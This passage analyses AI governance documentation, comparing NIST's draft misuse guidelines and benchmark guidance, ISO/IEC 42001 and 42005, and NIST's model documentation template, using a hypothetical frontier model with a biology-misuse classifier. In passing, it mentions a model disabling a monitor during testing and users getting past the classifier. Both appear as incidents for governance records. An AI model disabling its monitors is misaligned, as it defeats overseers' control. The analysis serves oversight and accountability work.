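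A developer could write down a qualitative threshold before training, such as "No release if the model could give a novice complete instructions." This would avoid relying on a numerical estimate. Nobody knows how to measure the probability of a biological attack to within a factor of ten, and a false number may be worse than a good description. The profile also still includes minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision, so a developer that used both documents, as NIST suggests it can, would have thresholds to compare against.

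NIST also changed the purpose of sharing records with others. In the July draft, sharing was meant to promote accountability, and recipients were to be independent of development and deployment and free to disclose deficiencies publicly. In the January draft, the purpose is to advance the science of AI safety, and the recipients are other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain. In both drafts, the record is a summary of who receives what, but under the January draft a developer could list only its own customers.

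The options for a dangerous model changed in a similar way. The July draft included modifying, delaying, or cancelling a deployment, and its table of safeguards included not developing a model at all. The January draft mentions modifying or delaying a deployment, and delaying development. Developers can still cancel, but the guidelines no longer prompt them to record that they considered it.

The January draft is also much longer. It includes a new section on the roles of other companies and outside evaluators, and NIST highlighted a new appendix on approaches to measurement. The new section directs outside evaluators to the documentation lists, particularly those for Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6, which together include 26 of the 36 records. Evaluators can use these records only if the developer agrees to share them.

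### What commenters asked for

Commenters made conflicting recommendations. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024. The Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the January draft.

*Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, praised the first draft, released in July, but asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. That draft already had a practice on reporting incidents to databases. The January draft has a similar practice and still lets each developer define which events count. NIST did not add a common reporting channel.

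The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commented on both drafts. In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the group accepted that the first draft covered only misuse but called misalignment, the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims, equally important. It encouraged NIST to expand the guidelines to cover misalignment or write similar ones for it. The second draft still covered only misuse.

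The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed other changes, including the wider guidance for companies in the supply chain and more detail on timing, but still made five requests, the first about risk thresholds. On documentation, this looks like the strongest objection to the January draft, since most of the other records lead up to a release decision that has no written limit.

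### A draft without a final version

NIST appears never to have finished the guidelines. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page still lists it as a second public draft. Part of the reason may be political. NIST had taken its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and part of its mandate, from the executive order that also led to the Generative AI Profile, and that order was revoked less than a week after the draft came out. The draft also rests on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, so NIST still had some basis for the work.

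The guidelines are still useful to developers as a checklist, but a company that says it follows NIST AI 800-1 should specify which draft it means. A company following the July 2024 draft would have written down its risk thresholds, while one following the January 2025 draft might not have.

The center has since worked on narrower guidance about evaluations. Its draft NIST AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026, covers automated benchmarks of language models and AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run evaluations at developers, deployers or outside testers, but also wants it to help people who read evaluation reports, such as those deciding which AI system to buy.

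Model M's developer could use AI 800-2 for the benchmark entries in its file (4.1(a) to 4.1(c)). The document would help much less with the release argument, because a well-reported score is not enough to decide whether to release a model. NIST notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and that they may be most useful when time, expertise or money is short. The agency decided not to publish the comments it received on this draft, so outsiders will find it harder to work out who influenced the final text.

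According to NIST's *New Report*, a companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, aims to improve the statistical validity of benchmark results. This matters for Model M because its developer reacted to a single high score. If that score would have varied a lot with a different sample of questions, the developer should report that too.

Some comments on AI 800-2 concerned agents, including Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presented research on how reliable agents are. A network of institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document refers readers to the AI 800-2 draft, among other sources, for the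 additional problems of testing agents.

NAAIMES leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, even simple automated checks of whether a model refuses. The red-team records in NIST's unfinished misuse guidelines are therefore still useful for documenting a classifier like Model M's.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Guidance has continued, however, and a developer preparing a file like Model M's could now consult NIST's November draft on uplift for the missing measurement.

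In October 2026 the center also published the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. If Model M disabled a monitor on its own during testing, these practices would apply instead of the misuse guidelines. They would not apply if a malicious user tricked Model M into helping with a weapon, because that would be misuse.

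The October practices include collecting and retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. They go further on reporting than the misuse guidelines, whose incident-reporting practice does not name the government as a recipient.

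## Documented information in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC designed ISO/IEC 42001 so that outside auditors can check an organisation's records, whereas a developer can claim to follow NIST's guidelines without any outside check of its records. To earn a certificate, an organisation must keep records of how it manages AI. An outside auditor compares them with what staff do and reports any gaps. The organisation doesn't have to publish any of these records, and it decides for itself how much risk to accept from its models.

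ISO (2023) defines "documented information" as information that an organisation has to control and maintain, along with the medium that holds it. The term covers procedures and evidence of results, and an auditor needs both. For example, a developer might have a procedure requiring two directors to approve every release, and the evidence would be the approval they signed for Model M.

India adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), so the clause numbers are the same. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, publishes a European edition.

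### How a management system works

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set and pursue goals. A bakery has a small one if the owner sets the oven temperature, staff log it, and somebody works out why a batch burned. The best-known ISO management system standards are ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic structure with other ISO management standards, so a company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse much of that work.

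Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which form a cycle:

- **Context (4):** The organisation works out its role, for instance as a producer or user of AI, and sets the system's boundaries.
- **Leadership (5):** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning (6):** The organisation sets objectives and risk criteria, assesses risks and effects on people, and chooses its safeguards.
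- **Support (7):** It provides resources, competent staff and control of documents.
- **Operation (8):** It carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes.
- **Evaluation (9):** It monitors results, audits itself, and reports to top management.
- **Improvement (10):** It corrects failures and looks for their causes.

Most of these requirements would suit any subject, but Sajewski (2024) points out in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* that clauses 6 and 8 go further than their equivalents in some other ISO standards, because organisations must assess how their AI could affect individuals and society. The general approach leaves some odd gaps for a frontier developer. Clause 4.1 requires every adopter to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but clauses 4 to 10 contain nothing specific about weapons, cyberattacks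 or models that evade their developer's control.

### Records in clauses 4 to 10

| Clause | What the organisation documents |
|---|---|
| 4.3 | Scope of the management system |
| 5.2 | AI policy |
| 6.1.1 | Actions taken to identify and address risks and opportunities |
| 6.1.2 and 8.2 | The risk assessment process, and the results of every assessment |
| 6.1.3 and 8.3 | The risk treatment process, the statement of applicability, and the results of every treatment |
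| 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Results of every impact assessment |
| 6.2 | AI objectives |
| 7.2 | Evidence that staff are competent |
| 8.1 | Enough to give confidence that processes ran as planned |
| 9.1 | Results of monitoring and measurement |
| 9.2.2 | The internal audit programme and its results |
| 9.3.3 | Results of management reviews |
| 10.2 | Failures to meet requirements, the response, and whether it worked |

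Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents* has 18 items but omits clause 8.1. That clause is easy to overlook because it names no particular document, and it probably gives auditors the most room for judgement.

An organisation has to design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results. It considers the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with its risk criteria. It has to assess the likelihood of each risk only "where applicable". A developer could reasonably use that qualifier to leave out the likelihood of biological attacks, which nobody can estimate well.

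Treatment means whatever the organisation does about a risk. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains. For Model M, an auditor could therefore ask who accepted the biology risk and when.

The risk criteria separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.1 requires organisations to establish and maintain them but does not explicitly require a written version. In practice, it would be hard to pass an audit without one. The certifier Schellman tells applicants that their documented process must include a comparison with the criteria.

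Clause 7.5 requires each document to have appropriate identification, such as a title, date and author, and to be reviewed and approved. Where applicable, the organisation must also control changes, access and retention. These controls could help establish whether a developer set its risk tolerance before or after it saw a worrying score, which NIST's January 2025 misuse guidelines leave open. If Model M's developer wrote down its criteria and kept earlier versions, the dates would show which came first.

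Under clause 9.2, internal auditors check whether the organisation meets its own requirements and those of the standard. The auditors can be employees if the audit is objective and impartial. Top management then reviews the whole system at planned intervals, considering audit results, past failures and what outsiders expect.

### The statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, in nine areas that range from policies to supplier relations. An organisation does not have to use all of them. It decides which controls its risk assessment makes necessary, then checks its choice against Annex A for omissions. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each control. Valid reasons for exclusion include that the risk assessment does not call for a control and that no outside rule requires it.

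Part of the statement for Model M's developer might look like this:

| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Yes | The developer must test for biological misuse before release |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | Customers may notice harms that the developer has missed |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | No | The scope covers models the developer sells, not AI tools its staff use |
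| Own control: biology classifier | Yes | Reduces the chance that a novice gets dangerous instructions |

An auditor might well challenge the third row if staff use Model M to write the company's code.

The last row is necessary because Annex A has no control for blocking dangerous requests. Organisations can add their own controls, and the statement's definition requires it to reflect every identified risk and the controls that address it. An auditor could therefore trace the biology risk from the assessment to the classifier. But if the developer never identified the risk in its assessment, comparing its controls with Annex A would not reveal the missing classifier.

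Of the 38 controls, 25 explicitly require documentation. Advisera treats all 38 as needing documents, which is defensible because clause 6.1.3 requires every necessary control to be available as documented information.

Annex B gives more detailed advice on each control. For verification and validation (A.6.2.4), for example, it suggests release criteria and acceptable error rates. However, organisations do not have to explain in the statement of applicability why they ignored any of this advice. Two developers could therefore both mark A.6.2.4 as included, even if one sets numerical limits for each dangerous capability and the other has a page of general testing principles.

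### Controls on information for outsiders

Five controls cover most of what people outside the organisation would learn.

**Technical documentation (A.6.2.7).** The organisation determines what documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other groups need, and provides it in an appropriate form. Annex B suggests a general description, usage instructions, technical limitations, information about the data, test records and changes since launch. This control is the closest the standard comes to a system card, but the organisation decides which groups get which parts.

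**Information for users (A.8.2).** The organisation gives users the information they need, which might include the system's purpose, its accuracy and relevant findings from the impact assessment. Annex B also advises organisations to document their criteria for deciding what to tell users. For Model M, following that advice could produce a written explanation of why customers did not see the biology score.

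Control A.8.3, on external reporting, requires the organisation to give users and others a way to report harmful effects. It does not require the organisation to publish or answer the reports.

**Incident communication (A.8.4).** The organisation writes a plan for telling users about incidents. Annex B notes that laws and contracts may specify which incidents to report, to whom, how quickly and in what detail. Where no such rule applies, the organisation can set a high bar for what counts as an incident.

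**Information for interested parties (A.8.5).** The organisation documents its obligations to report information about the system. A developer with few legal or contractual obligations would have a short list.

A sixth control, A.3.3, covers reporting concerns about the organisation's own conduct. Annex B recommends options for confidential or anonymous reports, protection from reprisals, and investigators with real powers. This control could matter more for safety than some of the controls aimed at users, because an employee may be the first to notice that a release went ahead without meeting the written criteria.

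### How certification works

Organisations can follow the standard without a certificate, or declare their own conformity. To get a certificate, they hire a certification body. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, by Davies, advises using one registered with the national accreditation body, which checks certifiers.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors mainly review documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the system works in practice, for instance by interviewing staff and sampling records. The certifier then decides whether to grant the certificate.

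A certificate lasts three years. According to the accreditor IAS (2021), surveillance audits take place in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Amtivo's *The Three-Year Certification Cycle* explains that surveillance auditors check whether the organisation has fixed earlier problems and look at any new activities. The recertification audit is about as thorough as the stage 2 audit.

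Certifiers in every field follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* introduces. ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a set of additional requirements for those who certify AI management systems. They address several ways in which an audit could go wrong:

- **Conflicts of interest.** Under clause 5.2.2.3, as reproduced in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from India's accreditation board, certifiers must not act as consultants to their clients or recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. An auditor who doubted Model M's classifier could not suggest a better one.
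- **Competence.** The document has general and specific requirements for technical competence. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the specific criteria to the fact that this is a new certification market. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for AIMS* (2026) also expects certifiers to define what their staff must know about technical, legal and regulatory developments.
- **Audit time.** A mandatory annex sets out how to determine the length of an audit, and NABCB has certifiers calculate it according to whether the client produces, provides or uses AI. Without such rules, certifiers could compete by offering quick audits.

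The contents list published by ISO (2025) also includes clauses on outside technical experts, special audits, and suspending or withdrawing certificates, and a certificate template. A certifier could therefore bring in a biologist to help audit Model M's developer, although a general AI auditor might not see the need.

The scope statement identifies the activities the certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes three roles that an organisation can certify: AI producer, provider and customer. A company could get a certificate as the provider of a chatbot without including the team that trains the underlying model.

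A narrow scope can also change who counts as top management, because ISO defines the term as the people who run the part of the organisation within scope. If the certificate covered only the API division, that division's head could sign the AI policy and accept the remaining risk, while the chief executive decided, outside the audited system, to release Model M. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first.

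### What an auditor would see for Model M

Suppose the certificate covers both training models and providing them through the API. The auditor could ask for these records:

| Record | Contents for Model M | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy (5.2) | A commitment to assess dangerous capabilities before release | Available to interested parties "as appropriate" |
| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | No release if the model could give a novice complete instructions | Nothing specified |
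| Risk assessment (8.2) | The biology score, and the staff's view that they can't rule out helping a novice | Nothing specified |
| Treatment plan and approval (6.1.3) | The classifier, and the managers who accepted the remaining risk | Nothing specified |
| Statement of applicability (6.1.3) | The controls chosen, and reasons for any exclusions | Controls available "as appropriate" |
| Impact assessment (8.4) | Possible effects on people and society, including foreseeable misuse | Optional |
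| Test plan (A.6.2.4) | How the developer tested the classifier, and the results it needed | Nothing specified |
| Deployment plan (A.6.2.5) | Conditions for launch, and whether the developer met them | Nothing specified |
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Limitations, instructions and changes since launch | What the developer decides each group needs |
| Monitoring (9.1) | Attempts to get past the classifier since launch | Nothing specified |
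| Corrective action (10.2) | How someone got past the classifier, the cause and the fix | Nothing specified |

The developer would have to give its customers some information, perhaps on a public web page. But it could satisfy the standard without publishing the biology score, the test of the classifier or the argument for release. A law or contract could still require disclosure.

An auditor can establish that the developer ran the biology test it planned, compared the result with its criteria and obtained the right approval, but would not normally repeat the test. Whether the test was good is a scientific question, and the auditor's view of it depends heavily on the audit team's expertise.

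The standard sets no maximum level of risk either. Suppose two developers' models get the same worrying score. One developer withholds its model because it has decided not to release any model that might help a novice. The other accepts the risk as long as its model is no more helpful than those already on the market, and releases it without a classifier. Both could conform if they followed their processes, recorded their decisions and met any legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* describes a draft European standard on risk management that likewise requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels.

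### What a certificate shows

Critics of quality certification used to object that a factory could get a certificate for a useless product, such as concrete life jackets, if it followed the documented procedure. The same objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because the certificate covers the management process and not the model. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and thinks it suits organisations already developing their own frameworks better than those looking for a complete set of rules.

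A comparison with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework supports the criticism. The framework's Measure 2.6 subcategory calls for a system to be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with its remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance. When NIST matched the framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it paired this subcategory with entries on testing, monitoring, event logs and risk assessment. These would all help a developer show that Model M was safe, but none of them requires the developer to do so.

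Developers can also release several models between annual audits. If Model M came out a month after the last audit, the auditor might not see its file until it had been on the market for almost a year, and might then sample a different model, while the public would see the same certificate throughout.

Process records let investigators check a developer's later claims. Suppose someone gets past Model M's classifier and obtains dangerous instructions. The developer says it always considered the classifier essential and tested it thoroughly before launch. An investigator with access to the records could check this claim against the dated risk criteria, test plan and managers' approval. Without controlled records, the investigator would have to rely on old emails and the memories of people with reason to remember things favourably.

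I think this reply is right about the records but only partly justifies the certificate. A developer could keep the same records without one. The certificate adds a regular outside check that the records exist and that staff use them, which makes it harder to let the process lapse when a launch is urgent. But only people who can see the file, such as a court, a regulator with the right powers, or a customer whose contract allows it, can later check the developer's claims. The developer also largely decides how long to keep the records, unless a law sets the period.

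The audits may also discourage precise commitments. Internal auditors check an organisation against its own requirements, so a developer that promises to block 99% of dangerous test requests fails if it blocks 97%, while one that promises "robust safeguards" could pass with a much worse classifier. A good auditor would press for something measurable, but the standard requires AI objectives to be measurable only "if practicable".

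Publishing a few of the records would make a certificate much more informative. The standard does not prevent Model M's developer from releasing the scope of its management system, its risk criteria and a redacted statement of applicability. Readers could then see which risks the developer had agreed to manage and what level of risk it considered acceptable, and compare both with Model M's system card.

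## Impact assessments under ISO/IEC 42005

An AI system impact assessment documents how an AI system could help or harm people and society. ISO/IEC 42001 requires adopters to carry out these assessments and keep the results, but leaves most of the method to them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on that method. It suits systems with a known purpose, such as a tool that sorts job applications. For a frontier model, it is much more useful for assessing everyday effects than the risk of a catastrophe.

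*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 42005. A summary by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, refers to "key requirements", but the standard's advice uses "should", so a developer could ignore much of it without breaching the standard.

If a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate writes into its own procedures that it will follow ISO/IEC 42005, its internal auditors have to check whether it does.

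Standards Australia has adopted ISO/IEC 42005 as *AS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025). Japan adopted it on 20 August 2026 as the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42005* (2026), with no changes to the technical content.

### Effects on people and risks to the organisation

ISO (2025) defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. An ordinary business risk assessment, by contrast, starts from what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives.

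An impact assessment is meant to record the harm an AI system does to people, whether or not the organization using it also loses anything. For example, if a landlord's tenant-screening system wrongly rejects people with foreign names, the landlord risks a fine, bad press and some lost rent, while the rejected families may have nowhere to live. If nobody ever finds out why the system rejected them, the landlord loses almost nothing, but the harm to the families is just as large.

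Impact assessments overlap with the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers consequences for individuals and societies. ISO expects organisations to use the results of their impact assessments in the risk assessment. Impact assessments also cover benefits, which a list of risks usually leaves out.

The difference matters most for the worst harms. A company cannot lose more than it owns, while a biological attack could cost far more than any company is worth. If Model M's developer counted only its own losses, it would treat an attack that killed a thousand people as roughly as bad as one that killed a million, since either could bankrupt it.

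### When to assess and who signs

Clause 5 covers the impact assessment process. The details here follow the final draft, dated 26 January (ISO, 2025), which has the same clause headings as the published edition.

The organisation decides when to assess a system, taking into account the law, its contracts, the system's level of risk and what customers expect. On its page about the standard, ISO (2025) recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after launch. An organisation can also choose to assess only its high-risk systems, in which case it should write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It might use a short version of the form to sort its systems. Because the organisation defines high-risk itself, a narrow definition could exempt most of its products.

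The organisation should consider a new assessment when something important changes, including:

- the intended use or the users;
- the data, type or performance of the system;
- the setting in which it operates;
- laws, contracts or internal policies;
- the sectors and places in which the organisation works.

The developer should finish the new assessment before making the change. This works for changes the developer controls, such as letting Model M run code or selling it to hospitals. It works less well if an outsider publishes a reliable way to bypass the classifier, because the change has already happened. The developer would then have to reassess quickly, and perhaps suspend access to biology answers in the meantime.

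The organisation also assigns responsibility for setting the scope, finding resources, talking to affected groups and arranging approval. The final draft mentions labour representatives among the people who could contribute. It does not specify who should approve an assessment, so Model M's developer could let a product manager approve everything. According to CMS, approval procedures should state who signs off and when someone outside the organisation has to validate the result. For example, the developer might let the product manager approve routine updates, but require the chief executive and an outside biosecurity specialist to approve anything that affects the biology risk.

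Organisations should set thresholds for sensitive uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on people, and restricted uses, which laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. Using Model M to make a weapon would be both, assuming the developer's terms forbid it. CMS lists legal requirements, stakeholder expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art as the basis for thresholds. It says organisations should document what happens when a use crosses one, such as escalation to senior staff. Crossing a threshold therefore leads to more review but doesn't necessarily stop a release, so these thresholds are weaker than the limits on unacceptable risk in NIST's July 2024 misuse guidelines.

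After approval, the organisation monitors the system and reviews the assessment periodically. It decides how to report results internally and externally while protecting sensitive information. It should also make the description of its process available to interested parties "where appropriate". A developer could follow all this advice without publishing any completed assessments.

### What the document contains

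Clause 6 covers the assessment itself, starting with its scope. The scope can be a whole system or one component, and can include the organisation's role, for example as a model provider or a product provider. The organisation then describes the system's capabilities, purpose, intended uses and unintended uses. An unintended use is any use the system was not designed for, so it can be harmless.

The next parts cover the data and its quality, the algorithms and models, and the deployment environment, including countries and languages. The organisation then identifies the people the system affects directly, along with other interested parties.

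The longest part is on impacts. CMS lists the subjects to consider as accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental effects. The organisation judges the magnitude and likelihood of each impact and records how its objectives interact, since a measure that serves one can damage another. Separate headings cover system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a final part covers the measures taken.

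Annex C is a taxonomy of harms and benefits that works as a checklist. Annex E is an adaptable example template that closely follows clause 6. In the final draft's contents list, the template has no separate heading for measures, so a developer would need to add one or describe its measures next to the harms they address.

Annex D helps organisations combine the assessment with others they already do, such as privacy, human rights or security assessments. A company that has documented its data for a privacy assessment can reuse that work.

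### Model M on the form

The developer would assess Model M together with its classifier, since customers can only use the two together. The final draft allows for a single assessment of interconnected AI systems. A completed form might contain these entries:

| Part of the form | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Writes, codes and answers questions; high score on biology benchmarks; uplift not measured |
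| Intended uses | Drafting, programming, research, customer service, and other uses that the terms allow |
| Unintended uses | Medical diagnosis without a clinician; making weapons |
| Data and model | Sources and quality of the training data; how the developer trained the model; known limitations |
| Deployment environment | API access; the countries and languages served; the languages in which the developer tested the classifier |
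| Directly affected parties | Customers, their users, and people about whom customers make decisions |
| Other interested parties | Workers whose jobs may change; public health agencies; the general public |
| Benefits | Cheaper software, faster research, help for people who cannot afford an expert |
| Harms | Wrong or biased answers, loss of privacy, lost work, possible help for an attacker |
| Failures | The classifier stops working, or blocks harmless requests |
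| Measures | Refusal training, the classifier, suspension of accounts |

Several parts carry over well. The heading on languages would prompt the developer to consider whether its classifier also blocks dangerous requests in Swahili or Korean. The part on interactions would reveal two drawbacks of the classifier, which reads every customer's requests and sometimes blocks a biology student's innocent question. A release argument limited to misuse could omit both drawbacks.

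The form also covers effects that NIST's misuse guidelines leave out. ISO's introduction mentions discriminatory outcomes, environmental harm and unwanted reductions in the workforce, none of which requires a malicious user. Some of these effects are visible only to the developer. If 300 employers used Model M to rank job applicants, each would see only its own decisions, but the same bias could lead all 300 to reject the same person.

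### Open-ended uses

The heading "Intended uses" is easy to fill in for a tenant-screening tool. The developer of Model M can list broad categories but can't describe the effects of each use, because its customers invent new uses every week. An entry such as "drafting text" could cover both a birthday card and a court filing.

The developer and the organisations that build on its model can sensibly divide the work. The developer assesses what all uses share, such as the model's capabilities, its typical errors and severe misuse. A hospital that builds a triage tool on Model M then assesses the tool's effects on patients. The hospital needs information from the developer to do this, but *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report on how organisations assess AI, found that many of them struggle to get the information they want from model developers and system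 providers. The developer could supply much of this information by sharing its ISO/IEC 42005 assessment.

The report also found that some organisations use one assessment for several comparable uses, although it was unclear when uses count as comparable. Model M's developer would face an extreme version of this problem.

### Misuse by people the developer never intended to serve

The final draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The definition comes from general product safety guidance, and its notes mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It covers standing on an office chair to change a light bulb, or a patient asking a general chatbot about a drug dose.

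A person trying to make a pathogen fits this heading less well. Arguing that Model M was never designed for terrorists, and so they aren't intended users, would be a poor excuse for leaving them out, since anyone can open an account and the developer's own test raised the concern. The developer can also record the risk elsewhere, because making a weapon is clearly both an unintended and a restricted use. Still, a developer filling in the form quickly could describe careless users in detail and give attackers one line. The threat profiles in NIST's misuse guidelines describe attackers much better.

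An edit to a heading also makes it slightly easier to leave out an unlikely harm. The final draft shows some of the editors' changes, and one version of its contents list has the heading "Actual and potential impacts". The published edition has the narrower "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". The editors may only have wanted consistency, since the template already used the published wording.

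### Rare and catastrophic harm

Rating harms by magnitude and likelihood causes a more serious problem. Suppose the developer uses a common method and scores each from 1 to 5, then multiplies the scores:

| Harm | Magnitude | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks a harmless question | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The model gives a user bad legal advice | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The model helps someone carry out a biological attack | 5 | 1 | 5 |

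The attack gets the same score as a minor annoyance and less than half the score of bad legal advice. The scale stops at 5, although an attack could be millions of times worse than a blocked question. The likelihood score is also mostly a guess.

ISO/IEC 42005 does not require organisations to multiply scores, and clause 5.7 lets them set their own impact scales. Model M's developer could add a "catastrophic" category and require that any harm in it be referred to the chief executive and an outside reviewer, however unlikely it seems. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to such models, similarly recommends a scale with criteria for rating impacts as severe or catastrophic, because foundation models often have greater capabilities than other AI systems and may reach more people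 in more fields.

The developer would still need evidence for the rating. The form has room for the biology score under capabilities but does not show how to run a good biology test or how strong a red team should be. A developer that already keeps the records described in NIST's misuse guidelines could summarise them on the form and refer to the originals.

### Published uses of the method

The profile for foundation models gives advice on how to assess impacts but does not assess a particular model. Other published work applies similar methods to narrower subjects. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes how to audit AI projects for their effects on sustainability and the public interest. It treats the topics in ISO/IEC 42005 as important for its method, including the system's purpose, its unintended use and misuse, and its effects on people. An auditor of a single project can usually find out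 what the project is for and whom it affects, which avoids the main difficulty with Model M.

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes a template that researchers developed with AI practitioners and compliance experts, starting from what regulations require. The paper, written while ISO/IEC 42005 was still a draft, noted that there was no consensus on what impact assessments should contain or how to report them to stakeholders and the public. ISO and IEC have since supplied a common list of contents, but each organisation still chooses who can read its assessment.

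## NIST's draft template for public model documentation

NIST's draft template, NIST AI 300-1, is a standard form for documents that developers publish about their models, whereas an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment can stay private. The July 2026 draft by Amironesei and Dunietz has the same eight headings for every model and requires only the first, which identifies the model. A developer could conform with a single line of text, so stricter requirements would have to come from profiles, the add-on documents that extend the template.

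### From pilot project to draft

NIST announced its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025. According to its project page, people it consulted had complained that AI standards took too long and needed a wider range of expertise. Slides by Dunietz show that the agency offered four topics and chose two, public documentation and testing. The other two were technical measures against the risks of synthetic content and a shared vocabulary for the parts of an AI system.

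The documentation topic originally covered "system and data characteristics", according to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025). NIST had replaced systems with models by the time it published an outline in September 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) explains that many people wanted guidance on documenting whole systems, but that researchers had studied the subject less. Because NIST chose to cover models, the template has no field for Model M's classifier.

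The outline had eight fields for models, with nearly the same names as in the later draft. It contained no requirements but recommended filling in all eight fields, and NIST asked reviewers which should be mandatory. The July 2026 draft requires one field, recommends another and makes six optional. The draft is stricter in that a claim of conformity can now be false, but it no longer recommends six of the fields.

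In the draft, NIST turned the outline's longer lists of subfields from suggestions into "default profiles" that a document can formally conform to. It also added a subfield on third-party evaluation. It kept the subfield on codes of conduct but dropped the outline's example, the G7's Hiroshima Process code.

NIST describes the next revision as "possibly final". It will then go to INCITS/AI and, if that committee agrees, to SC 42. Dunietz's slides show the draft entering the formal process "at an advanced stage", which could make the process shorter than the three years that ISO/IEC 42001 took. National bodies in SC 42 could still change any of the fields.

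### Eight fields and one requirement

| Field | What it covers | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying Descriptors | Name, version and other details that identify the model | Required | Required |
| 2. Intended Use | Applications for which the developer designed the model | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage Rights and Restrictions | Licence and terms | Optional | Required if outsiders use the model under set terms |
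| 4. Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| 5. Training | Training methods and data | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Evidence of quality, fitness for use and risks | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and Monitoring | Updates, monitoring, incidents and retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | Policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

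A separate template for datasets has seven fields. It requires identifying details, and recommends information on the data's composition and origin and on governance.

A document conforms to the base template if it meets three conditions. Each field it contains must hold information that fits the field's description, and nothing irrelevant. The document must include every required field. If information that fits a field appears anywhere in the document, that field must be present and hold the information or point to it.

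The last rule matters most. If Model M's developer mentions its biology score in the introduction to its system card, the card must also have an Evaluation field that contains the score or refers to it, even though that field is otherwise optional. The rule does not require the developer to publish the score, but readers can conclude that a conforming document with no Evaluation field contains no test results. They still can't tell whether the developer ran no tests or kept the results private.

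The rule also makes comparison easier. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing a machine-readable version of each document alongside the human-readable one, so a researcher could collect the same field from hundreds of models with a short program. Developers with long system cards could probably keep them as they are and add a table at the front listing the relevant pages for each of the eight fields. Developers can also add their own top-level fields.

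NIST requires so little partly because the template has to suit every kind of model, including small predictive ones that could not conceivably help anyone make weapons. The agency also says that demand for a standard came mostly from industry, which wanted documentation to be quicker and easier to write and read. Safety is one of several purposes, and the draft gives at least as much attention to helping people find, compare and reuse models.

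### The shortest document that conforms

For Model M, this would satisfy the base template:

> **Identifying Descriptors:** Model M, version 1.0, available through the developer's API.

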